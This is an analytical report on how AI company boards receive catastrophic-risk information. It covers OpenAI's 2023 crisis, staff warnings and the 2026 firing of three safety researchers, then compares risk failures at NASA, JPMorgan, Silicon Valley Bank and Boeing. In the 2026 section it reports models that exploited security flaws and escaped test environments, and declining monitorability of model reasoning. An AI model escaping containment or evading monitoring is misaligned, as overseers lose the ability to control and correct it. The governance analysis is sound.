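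The best-documented paper to reach directors in 2023 was a 52-page memo by Sutskever. He testified in October 2025 that the independent directors had asked him to collect evidence (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He sent the memo by disappearing email to Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, but not to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions about removing him "disappear".

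Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. One section alleged that Altman had lied to her about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about the deployment safety board, the internal group that reviewed new models. Sutskever testified that he had not spoken to Kwon and didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo, the model at issue, had gone through the review or whether Altman had supported one. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said.

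Sutskever kept a financial stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he had some reason to make concessions that helped it. But this concession is more credible because it also made his own memo look careless.

Murati's own deposition is stronger evidence because she described a conversation she took part in. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. This appears to be the same episode. She runs a rival AI company, which gives her a motive to criticise OpenAI, but in 2023 she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and pressed the board to justify removing him. Her testimony supports the claim that Altman gave her wrong information, but does not establish whether the model skipped the review.

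Musk's lawyers alleged that it did. They paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, $1,500 an hour to testify as an expert, and he was asked to assume that the allegation was true. He said that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. His fee is a reason to check his reasoning carefully, but it holds up. If one model in 50 has a serious flaw, a company that skips every review will still release a model without one 98% of the time.

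The memo listed people the directors might want to talk to. Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had followed up with them, and he had not discussed doing so with the other directors. He testified that the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman.

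The directors had a reason for secrecy, since open interviews could have alerted the person they were investigating. But secrecy also kept them from checking their information, and WilmerHale later criticised the lack of a full inquiry. Directors can avoid much of this problem by regularly meeting the people who assess risk, even when nothing is wrong. Talking to a researcher then doesn't signal that the board is planning to fire anyone, and directors can ask directly whether a model went through its review.

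Directors also need enough technical knowledge to understand what they are told. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Christiano's appointment added a specialist to the board, but not until September 2026, nearly three years after the crisis.

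### Warnings and a reorganisation in 2026

In 2026 the disclosures about OpenAI came mainly from staff. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees emailed top executives because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times viewed the messages and reported that the executives ignored the warnings, in an article that The Straits Times carried as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives told the employees that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

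The emails show that senior management knew about the concern, but not that any director did. Directors should see what staff report through the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires, but an email to an executive may not go through that channel. An employee who emails the person in charge of the tests directly could therefore be less likely to reach the board than one who files an anonymous complaint.

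Hindsight makes these emails look more decisive than they may have seemed at the time. Journalists have more reason to look for warnings that came before an incident than for warnings that didn't. If executives receive 50 serious warnings a year and one precedes an incident, that one will look obvious afterwards. A board can't investigate all 50, but it can ask for a list of those that management rejected, with the reason for each. In this case the recorded reason would have been the release schedule, which is not evidence that the tests were safe.

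OpenAI disclosed in August that, before the Hugging Face breach, it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A monitoring tool sent an alert on June 27, 24 days before OpenAI told the public about the breach. The date the directors first heard would show whether the delay was in recognising the problem or in reporting it. The company needs better monitoring if staff didn't understand the alert, or a rule about when to tell the board if they understood it and didn't pass it on.

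The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which OpenAI denied. The dispute raises the question of whether anyone there still has an overall view of catastrophic risk. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because, as Constantin noted, neither side disputed that senior staff within existing teams were responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin acknowledged that it was a mistake not to ask OpenAI for comment before publishing.

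Who combines this group's results matters more to a director than whether OpenAI still calls it a team. If three specialists each report a 2% risk from their own area, the total could be close to 6%, but a board that receives three separate papers may remember only that each risk was low. All three specialists might also rely on the same monitoring system without realising it. Jain might already check for this, in which case the directors could ask to see the combined estimate and the assumptions that the three areas share.

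Dividing the work also has a benefit, since a biology specialist is likely to judge a biological threat better than a generalist would. But one executive may become the only person who sees all the assessments together. The board would then depend on her summary, even if three people below her disagreed with it. Neither OpenAI's denial nor the original report establishes whether the Safety and Security Committee approved the change or heard about it beforehand.

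### The October letter from three dismissed researchers

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. On October 8 the three published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups.

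The two sides disagree about both the reasons and the rules.

| | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | OpenAI told him orally that it was because of how he communicated with METR | No link to METR or the Hugging Face incident |
| Wang | OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email; she had been given it for recruiting and had asked to have it removed | No specific reason made public |
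| Balesni | He worked with other companies on keeping models easy to monitor, and removed sensitive details before sharing material | No specific reason made public |
| The rules | Policies for the investigation were still developing | The three broke clear policies on sensitive information |

OpenAI, which fired three safety researchers, said it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

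Outsiders can't judge between these accounts, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers are defending their reputations. The committee could judge between them fairly easily by comparing the dates of the policies with the dates of the messages, and by asking why OpenAI gave Korbak his reason orally. OpenAI said it acted after a "thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), so there should be a file for the directors to read.

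The dismissals could affect what directors hear in future even if OpenAI was right. To use invented numbers, suppose ten researchers notice a flaw in a risk rating and each has a 20% chance of raising it. The chance that at least one does so is 89%. If they become more afraid and each one's chance falls to 5%, the chance that anyone raises it falls to 40%. Staff might be reassured if OpenAI explained exactly which rules the three had broken. The letter asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help reduce this fear whoever was right about the dismissals.

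In the letter, Korbak and colleagues also warned that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. They mentioned a drop in how well people could monitor the reasoning of "Astra-class models". Korbak had worked on finding the cause. They urged OpenAI not to go ahead with developments that would make monitoring worse while it still relied on monitoring for safety. They gave no figure for how much the decline in monitorability raised the risk. If monitoring is a key assumption behind Astra's safeguards, the committee should ask management how much the risk estimate would change without it.

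Balesni's account also suggests that some researchers could talk to directors. The letter says his work with other companies took place "in coordination and discussion with board members" and top executives. The three also mentioned rumours that they had shared a "board-level memo", and said OpenAI had never raised this with them. The public doesn't know what the memo contained or whether the rumours were true. If the memo was about risk, directors would want to know who wrote it and whether they had received all of it.

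David Robinson also left OpenAI in 2026, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. People often resign for several reasons, so a resignation alone doesn't show which part of a risk assessment someone doubted, or whether they had already told a director. A director could find out by conducting the exit interviews of staff who work on catastrophic risk, without management present. Departing staff have less to fear from the chief executive, though they may still own shares or want a good reference.

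### Where the information stopped

| Episode | What directors received | What they allegedly did not receive | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT launch, 2022 | News on Twitter, according to Toner | Advance notice | Whether anyone had written a risk assessment they could have seen |
| Safety processes before the 2023 crisis | Information from Altman | Accurate information | Which processes, and how serious the errors were |
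| GPT-4 Turbo review | Sutskever's memo, sent to three directors | Nothing specific | Whether the model went through the review |
| Staff emails about testing, 2026 | No confirmed warning | Nothing specific | Whether executives passed on the concern |
| Preparedness reorganisation, 2026 | No confirmed briefing | Nothing specific | Who gives the board a combined assessment |
| Dismissals, October 2026 | A letter addressed to the safety committee | Nothing specific | Whether directors saw the investigation's evidence |
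| Robinson's and Coxon's departures, 2026 | No confirmed briefing | Nothing specific | Whether either had raised concerns with a director |

These cases most strongly support the claim that news reaches directors late. Two former directors with different interests described the ChatGPT launch in similar terms, and people are unlikely to misremember a fact as simple as a launch date. The evidence on incidents is weaker. OpenAI's disclosures about the Hugging Face breach give dates for the first alert and the public announcement, but don't show when its directors learned of the breach.

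The evidence is mixed on whether risk assessors can reach directors directly. Sutskever sent his memo to three directors, but he sat on the board and they had asked for the memo. Balesni says he dealt with board members, and OpenAI has had a hotline since 2024. These channels depended on rank, personal contacts or willingness to file a complaint, so a director could not rely on them to learn that an ordinary researcher thought a rating was too low.

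There is hardly any evidence in these disputes that management removed dissent from the summaries it gave directors. Showing that would require comparing a board paper with the objections it left out, and nobody has published both. The two employees' emails show that executives rejected a warning, but not that they hid it. The closest documented example is still Anthropic's February Risk Report, which left out the five survey answers that had changed.

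Almost all of this testimony concerns OpenAI, which has had a public boardroom crisis, a trial and a series of disputes with its staff. There is much less about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, perhaps because their directors are better informed or because their employees have had fewer occasions to testify.

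## Risk figures that misled decision-makers in other industries

Nobody has published an AI company's board papers alongside the evidence behind them, but investigators with the power to demand documents have done this in other industries. Four cases are especially well documented: the space shuttle Challenger, JPMorgan's trading losses in 2012, the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, and the Boeing 737 MAX. In each case, decision-makers relied on a risk figure that was too low, and somebody in the organisation already had information showing why.

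### Challenger: 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its solid-fuel boosters, letting hot gas escape. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* points out that, at management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

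People also disagreed about individual components. Feynman collected estimates of the chance that the main engines, which worked properly on Challenger's last flight, would cause a mission to fail.

| Who estimated | Chance of failure per mission |
| --- | --- |
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Feynman | At least 1 in 500 |
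| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman's own figure is crude, but anyone can check it. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half and three in the second. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more unexpected failure. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so that is one failure in 500 missions. He treated this as a minimum because it left out problems that engineers knew about but had not solved.

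Management's figure had a much weaker basis. In a 1985 safety analysis, NASA officials set aside the record of unmanned rockets because the shuttle carried people, and wrote that "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. In a later memoir, he described a NASA report that gave a tiny failure probability to each engine part, and he concluded that somebody had picked these values to make the total come out at 1 in 100,000. Staff can work backwards from a desired total in this way, and a director who sees a long chain of component estimates could easily assume that they started from the evidence. One way to check is to ask staff what evidence would have led them to a different value for a particular component.

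The shuttle's flight record did little to settle the disagreement. The shuttle had flown 24 successful missions before Challenger's last flight. The chance of such a record was 79% if the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, and almost 100% if it was management's figure of 1 in 100,000. The record therefore favoured management's figure by a factor of only about 1.3.

Gas had eroded O-rings on several space shuttle flights before the Challenger accident, which was a warning because the design did not allow for any erosion. NASA officials noted that a ring in an experiment had failed only at three times the depth of the worst erosion, and claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor at all. An AI company would make the same mistake if monitors caught a model doing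 something that training was supposed to prevent and staff counted the catch as evidence of safety.

A study by Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, would have exposed the problem. He had reviewed past flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs, and that special care might bring the figure slightly below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk. For management's figure to be right, the whole vehicle had to be about a thousand times safer than Feynman's most optimistic estimate for one booster.

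NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two. If management's estimate had been right, the chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million. NASA's retrospective analysis, done near the end of the programme, put the risk on the early flights at roughly 1 in 10. Even the engineers had probably been too optimistic, so the highest estimate decision-makers hear can still be too low.

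### JPMorgan: a new model that halved the reported risk

Banks often measure trading risk by value-at-risk, the daily loss a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days (one in 20 at JPMorgan). In January 2012, trades by JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out, pushed the bank over its value-at-risk limit. Late that month the office switched to a new model, and its reported value-at-risk fell from $132 million to $66 million. The traders had not cut their risk, and over the first quarter they roughly tripled the size of the portfolio that held those trades.

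In April the bank reported an average of $67 million for the quarter. In May it went back to the old model and corrected this to $129 million. The trades lost at least $6.2 billion, according to the 2013 report of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

The new model contained an arithmetical error. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates. According to Financial Advisor magazine's account of JPMorgan's internal report, it divided by their sum instead. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct answer is 10 divided by 105, or 9.5%. The spreadsheet gave 10 divided by 210, or 4.8%. The error halves every result, so markets look half as volatile as they are. It may not explain the whole fall in value-at-risk, because the bank could not establish when the error entered the spreadsheet or how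 many instruments it affected.

JPMorgan admitted that the checks that should have caught the error were not "as rigorous as [they] should have been". The model's author had never built one of this kind, and he worked for the traders, not the risk managers, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*. Staff also copied data into spreadsheets by hand. The news site Common Dreams (2013) argued that the bank adopted the model to cover up its limit breaches. Carelessness would explain the errors just as well, and the risk figures would have been equally misleading.

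Reviewers could have tested the model against daily results. In a quarter with 60 trading days, losses should exceed a correct value-at-risk figure on about three days. If results follow a bell curve and the reported figure is half what it should be, losses will exceed it on about 12 days, four times as often as they should. A director can see from that count that something is wrong with the figure without understanding the formula.

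But even with a correct value-at-risk figure, the directors would have had no warning of a loss this large, because the figure shows only how often losses will pass a certain point, not how large they will then be. The final loss was 48 times the corrected quarterly average. Anyone assessing the risk of a catastrophe needs a measure of how large the worst losses could be.

JPMorgan had such a measure, which projected in February 2012 that the trades could lose $6.3 billion, and a key risk manager dismissed the result as "garbage", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors Ignored Risks*. Directors most needed to see this projection and the risk manager's reply. The measure covered a longer period and much rarer losses than value-at-risk, so the two figures should have differed, but a gap of nearly a hundredfold deserved an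 explanation. The projection came close to the final loss partly by luck, because the traders kept adding to their positions after February.

The bank closely examined an alarming result but accepted a reassuring one after a weak review. Anthropic did something similar on a small scale when it followed up only with the five employees whose survey answers suggested that its model was more capable.

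Management also had warnings from limit breaches. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 in the first four months of 2012, about four per trading day, and found that staff routinely reported them to managers but that these reports did not prompt a thorough review. JPMorgan's own task force found a failure to escalate the problem to the bank's senior management and the board, according to the magazine CFO. The task force also concluded that Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told".

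### Silicon Valley Bank: an assumption about deposits

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits that customers could withdraw at any time and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. One way the bank measured this risk was to estimate how far a rise in rates would reduce the value of its assets minus its liabilities. That estimate depends on how long deposits stay. If customers leave their money for years at low interest, the bank gains from this cheap funding when rates rise, which offsets some of the loss on the bonds.

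A hypothetical bank illustrates how much this assumption matters. It has $100 billion in assets with an average life of four years and $92 billion in deposits, leaving $8 billion in capital. A rise of two percentage points in interest rates cuts the value of the assets by about 8%, or $8 billion. If deposits stay for one year on average, they offset about $1.8 billion of that loss, and the bank loses 77% of its capital. If they stay for three years, they offset $5.5 billion, and the bank loses 31%. Changing the assumption from one year to three cuts the reported risk by more than half without any change in the bonds the bank owns.

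The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, led by vice chair Michael Barr, found that the bank had done something very similar. The bank had breached its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it changed its model to assume that deposits would stay longer, which reduced the reported risk without reducing the actual risk. Over the same period it removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates. A consultant's study gave the new assumption some support, but the reviewers considered the assumption poorly founded because many of the deposits were recent, customers tend to move their money sooner when rates rise, and the bank's clients were unusual.

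On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling bonds. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after that.

The reviewers found that management had not given the directors adequate information about the bank's risks, and that the directors had not held management accountable. For example, management's updates did not properly highlight problems with liquidity, the bank's ability to meet withdrawals, until November 2022. On interest rates, the bank's staff had everything they needed to produce a single sheet showing the same balance sheet under the old and new deposit assumptions. Directors would have seen from it that the improvement came entirely from the assumption, and they could then have asked why anyone expected technology start-ups to leave their money in place.

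### Boeing: four seconds to react

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS pushed the plane's nose down repeatedly after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Stockholders sued Boeing's directors in Delaware, and the judge, Morgan Zurn, let their claim go ahead in 2021. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' specific allegations are true, so her account of the facts is not a verdict. The directors stressed in their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that she had only a partial record.

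According to *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), Boeing's internal analyses found that MCAS could cause a "catastrophic" failure if a pilot took more than ten seconds to recognise and respond to it. The analysts assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, so they concluded that a hazardous event was nearly inconceivable.

This assumption mattered because aviation rules require stronger safeguards for systems whose failures would be more severe. American guidance allows a "major" failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one only once in a billion, and no single fault may cause a catastrophe. American accident investigators reported in 2019 that Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". That classification is defensible if pilots react in four seconds, and one sensor may then be enough. But if some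 pilots take more than ten seconds, the failure counts as catastrophic, so the allowed failure rate is 10,000 times lower and the design needs a second sensor.

A typical reaction time also doesn't reflect the slow reactions that cause crashes. Suppose most pilots respond within four seconds but 5% (an invented figure) take more than ten. One activation in 20 could then be catastrophic. AI companies make similar assumptions when they rely on staff to notice an alert and step in.

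In its 2014 assessment for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing also did not consider that MCAS might activate repeatedly, and it did not update the assessment after changing the software to work at low speeds.

According to the stockholders, none of this reached the board. Three people present when the directors approved the 737 MAX in 2011 said that no director asked about the safety implications of fitting larger engines to the old design. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. Neither Boeing's internal safety review board nor employees who worried about the plane had a way to report to the directors.

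The directors asked for little more after the first crash. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, first wrote to them about it a week later, in a half-page email in which he called the fleet safe and did not mention MCAS. Their first call about the crash was optional, and there are no minutes of it. At their December meeting they gave five minutes to eight items, including disruption to deliveries of the plane, and another five to a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February they formally postponed any investigation of their own.

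The internal analysis, which contained both numbers, would have exposed the problem. A director with no knowledge of engineering could have asked how often pilots take longer than ten seconds and who had timed them.

An even plainer warning existed by the time the board postponed its investigation. Soon after the first crash, the FAA estimated that the existing fleet would average one fatal crash every two to three years unless Boeing corrected the software, and Boeing agreed in its own assessment. At that rate, the chance of another crash within 132 days, the actual gap between the two crashes, was between 11% and 17%. Muilenburg later acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the fleet shortly after the first crash.

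### Directors' duty of oversight

Delaware's rules on director oversight come from a 1996 case, *Caremark*, and later decisions that built on it. Stockholders can hold directors personally liable for poor oversight if the directors made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting risks, or if they had such a system and consciously ignored what was reported through it. In either case, the directors must have acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were failing in their duty. Even gross negligence is not enough. The judge in *Caremark* called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment.

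*Marchand v. Barnhill*, the case about Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream, gave stockholders something more concrete to look for. The Delaware Supreme Court pointed out that Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety and no process requiring management to report on it. Managers had received warnings that the board's minutes never mentioned, and had given the directors favourable information while omitting unfavourable reports.

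Zurn found nearly the same failings in the allegations against Boeing's directors. She let the stockholders pursue both kinds of claim. She allowed the second kind because the directors had treated the first crash as a public relations and litigation problem. Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas (2021), in *Boeing*, described her ruling as one of a series in which the court had let such claims over product safety proceed. The settlement paid Boeing $237.5 million and required a board committee on aerospace safety.

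The same judge reached the opposite result in August 2026, when she dismissed *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026). The case concerned a panel called a door plug, which blew off a 737 at about 15,000 feet in January 2024 because workers had removed four bolts to make a repair and not put them back. By then the directors were discussing safety at every board meeting, and the new committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The stockholders devoted 95 pages to reports the directors had received, and argued that the directors had ignored these warnings. Zurn found that many of the reports described ordinary business risks, others had nothing to do with the door plug, and management was already working on the problems it had reported. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*,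 concluded that bad faith remains difficult to plead even after a headline-grabbing event.

Directors who regularly discuss a rating of "very low" would almost certainly fulfil their duty of oversight, even if the rating rested on a badly worded survey. Good reporting doesn't guarantee safety either. Boeing's directors received a 2023 report that efforts to stop workers from wrongly certifying tasks as complete had not yet produced meaningful improvement, and a few months later a plane flew with bolts missing.

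Zurn also distinguished between business risks, where judges defer to directors, and breaches of the law, where directors have no discretion. Most judgements about catastrophic AI risk probably fall into the first category, because few laws limit that risk. But California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a report that the company has broken its framework could be a much clearer legal warning than a report that its risk estimate is doubtful.

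A company's lawyers might still advise directors not to ask for frank estimates, because stockholders can obtain board papers and quote them in a lawsuit. The Boeing rulings give directors good reason to resist that advice. In 2021 Zurn thought it reasonable to infer that if evidence in the directors' favour was missing from the documents Boeing had handed over, it did not exist. In 2026 she refused to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty.

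### How far the comparison with AI holds

These four cases are famous because they ended badly, so a director could draw the wrong lesson from them. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 companies change a model in a way that lowers their reported risk. Of those 200, 3% later collapse, compared with 1% of the rest. Investigators who study all 14 collapses would find such a change in six of them and might take it for the cause. In this example the change does triple the risk of collapse, but 97% of the companies that make it do not collapse. A director therefore has good reason to ask about such a change, without assuming that somebody is hiding something.

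Silicon Valley Bank shows the same difficulty with real figures. American banks together had about $620 billion in unrealised losses on their securities at the end of 2022, and very few of them failed. Investigators also pay less attention to risks that officials overstated than to those they understated. One exception is the study that the American health secretary commissioned after the government vaccinated more than 40 million people in 1976 against a swine flu pandemic that never came. Challenger and Boeing were both cases of false reassurance, so a board that learned only from them would hear almost nothing about false alarms.

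Hindsight is less of a problem for the key documents, because staff produced most of them before the failures. Ullian had counted the rocket failures, the $6.3 billion projection existed in February 2012, and Boeing's analysts had recorded both the four-second and ten-second figures. But hindsight does make these documents easier to find. JPMorgan's directors would have had to pick out one projection among hundreds of limit breaches and many other risk reports.

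A more serious difference is that AI companies lack loss data. Ullian had nearly 2,900 flights to count, JPMorgan had daily profits and losses, and Silicon Valley Bank could look up the price of its bonds. Without such a record, an AI company's board could rely on a figure as wrong as NASA's, and nobody could prove it wrong.

Several of the errors could have been found without any record of disasters. Reviewers could have found JPMorgan's faulty formula by working through one example. Silicon Valley Bank's staff could have run their model twice, once with the old method and once with the new. Boeing could have timed more pilots in a simulator. An AI company can run similar checks by working through its calculations by hand, applying its old and new methods to the same evidence, and recording people's slowest response times to planted incidents as well as the average.

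All four organisations also had a rule that stood in the way of something they wanted to do, and people changed a definition or an assumption, which let them carry on. At the two banks, the rule was a risk limit. At Boeing, a more severe classification would have meant redesigning the system. NASA had followed an FAA practice that treats a crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure. When cracks kept appearing, officials proposed to count only a completely broken blade as a failure. Feynman wrote that no engine had yet failed under this definition.

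Capability thresholds put AI companies under similar pressure. Anthropic's new wording for its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons may be an improvement, and NASA's new rule for turbine blades may have been one too. Feynman conceded that cracks might always grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them in time, but asked how well anyone knew that. Three engines had run for long periods with a few cracked blades, and no blade had broken.

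## What a board paper on catastrophic risk should contain

Regulators of banks, insurers and nuclear plants have told companies for decades how to document a risk estimate and who should check it. Some of their rules depend on a long record of losses, which AI companies don't have, but many would work without one because they cover assumptions, the independence of reviewers, and what to write down when nobody can test an estimate against events.

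### Rules for banks

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and another American bank regulator issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on models, by which they meant methods of calculation, not AI systems. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) later adopted the same text. The central idea in the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. They need a reason to look for faults, the skill to find them and enough influence to have them fixed. An AI researcher who owns a lot of company stock may be skilled enough to find faults but have no reason to look for them. An outside reviewer may have both the skill and the reason, but no way to make the company change a rating.

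The guidance asked banks to document each model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works, its limitations and its most important assumptions. The people who validated a model were generally not supposed to have developed or used it, or to have a stake in the result. They needed explicit authority to take their findings to more senior people. Internal auditors then checked whether the whole system worked and reported to the board. Auditors who had helped validate models were not supposed to take part in that check.

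Banks sometimes have too little data to validate a model before they use it. FDIC guidance asked them to disclose this to users and senior management, and to add other controls to compensate for the uncertainty. There is also too little data to validate any estimate of catastrophic AI risk before it is used. The guidance also warned that people rarely challenge a model when its result benefits them.

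JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank were both subject to SR 11-7 when they switched to methods that lowered their reported risk, so guidance alone doesn't produce effective challenge.

Regulators withdrew the guidance on April 17, 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps effective challenge but has only two sentences on documentation and no passage on directors. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, though the regulators plan to ask for information about both, according to KPMG (2026). The withdrawn version is a better template for an AI company.

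Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects more of directors. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) have applied since May 2024 to banks that calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Under these principles, directors should receive regular reports on significant model risks, changes in performance and compliance with the bank's own rules. They should also challenge the results of the most important models and understand the conditions under which those models work. The PRA warns that a model becomes riskier when a bank uses it outside the range of its data. Estimates of a catastrophe that has never happened are always outside that range. The PRA extended its guidance to models used in stress tests in the same month that American regulators loosened theirs (Lagan, *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*).

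The American and British rules also treat ratings in words differently. The withdrawn American guidance counted a method based entirely on expert judgement as a model only if it produced a number. This excluded methods that produced a rating such as "low", although regulators wanted rigorous controls on those too. The British definition includes results in words if a quantitative method produced them. An AI company's documentation rules should cover every rating, since staff could otherwise avoid the paperwork by leaving out the number.

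British banks objected that the PRA was imposing unrealistic duties on directors. The PRA replied in *PS6/23* (2023) that boards could delegate much of the work to committees or executives, but that directors still needed a general understanding of model risk and the ability to challenge management. Similarly, the boards of EU insurers need collective knowledge of financial and actuarial analysis, according to the Society of Actuaries in Ireland (2016), so not every director has to be an expert. An AI company's board could likewise make sure that at least two directors can follow a technical argument, because if only one could, the others would have trouble telling when that director was wrong.

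### Insurers and nuclear plants

Larger American insurers must assess their own risks and capital at least once a year. Under the *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) Guidance Manual* (2022) from the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, they should describe their methods, key assumptions and time span. They should also give results for normal and bad conditions, and explain how they combined their risks and what changed since the previous year, and why. If no quantitative method is well established for a risk, they may assess it in words.

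Under the California Insurance Code, an executive signs the insurer's report to attest that the insurer applies the process the report describes and that the board or a committee received a copy. This requirement gives the executive a reason to check before signing, but the attestation covers only what that person knows and believes. An Anthropic executive who didn't know about the missing biological filters could have signed the February report in good faith.

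Under the manual, large international groups should also explain how their risk staff stay independent of the people who take risks, and how auditors give the board their own assessment of the controls. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that European regulators wanted insurers' boards to steer how the company performs the risk assessment as well as challenge its results. A board that sees only the results can question the method only after management has chosen it.

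The summary of a risk study can badly mislead its readers, as nuclear regulators found in the 1970s. In 1975 a study led by Norman Rasmussen for the American government estimated the chance of reactor accidents by tracing the chains of equipment failures and human errors that could cause them. A review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that it couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty, and that the executive summary described the study poorly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, two months before a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island.

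Operators of American nuclear plants now need a peer review of any risk calculation they use to support a request to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The reviewers can't have worked on the parts they examine, and the operator has to resolve their findings or explain why the findings don't affect the request. Operators also have to identify each assumption for which a reasonable alternative would give a different answer. Analysts can calculate a range for uncertain inputs, but no calculation covers the scenarios they left out, so they must discuss these separately. They generally compare the average of the range, not the median, with the NRC's limits.

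### Internal audit and risk committees at AI companies

Proposals for AI companies borrow from these industries. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every risk have a named owner responsible for managing it. Directors would oversee executives' decisions about risk, and an independent audit function would challenge them. The company would also set the level of risk it tolerates and use it to calculate, in advance, how well safeguards must perform for each level of dangerous ability that a model reaches in tests. Development would stop if the safeguards couldn't perform that well. One of the framework's examples is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

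Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, argued in 2023 that frontier AI companies need an internal audit team that reports to the board and is independent of senior management. The team could find weak practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and take reports from whistleblowers. Outside reviewers usually examine what a company has agreed to show them, but internal auditors work there all year and can check places nobody thought to include, such as a platform for contractors.

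Internal auditors are still employees. If the chief executive sets their budget and can dismiss their head, they have much the same incentives as the people they audit. A committee of directors should control the budget and any dismissal instead. The committee can also spend a day on a paper that might get an hour at a full board meeting. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could already do this.

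### A worked example

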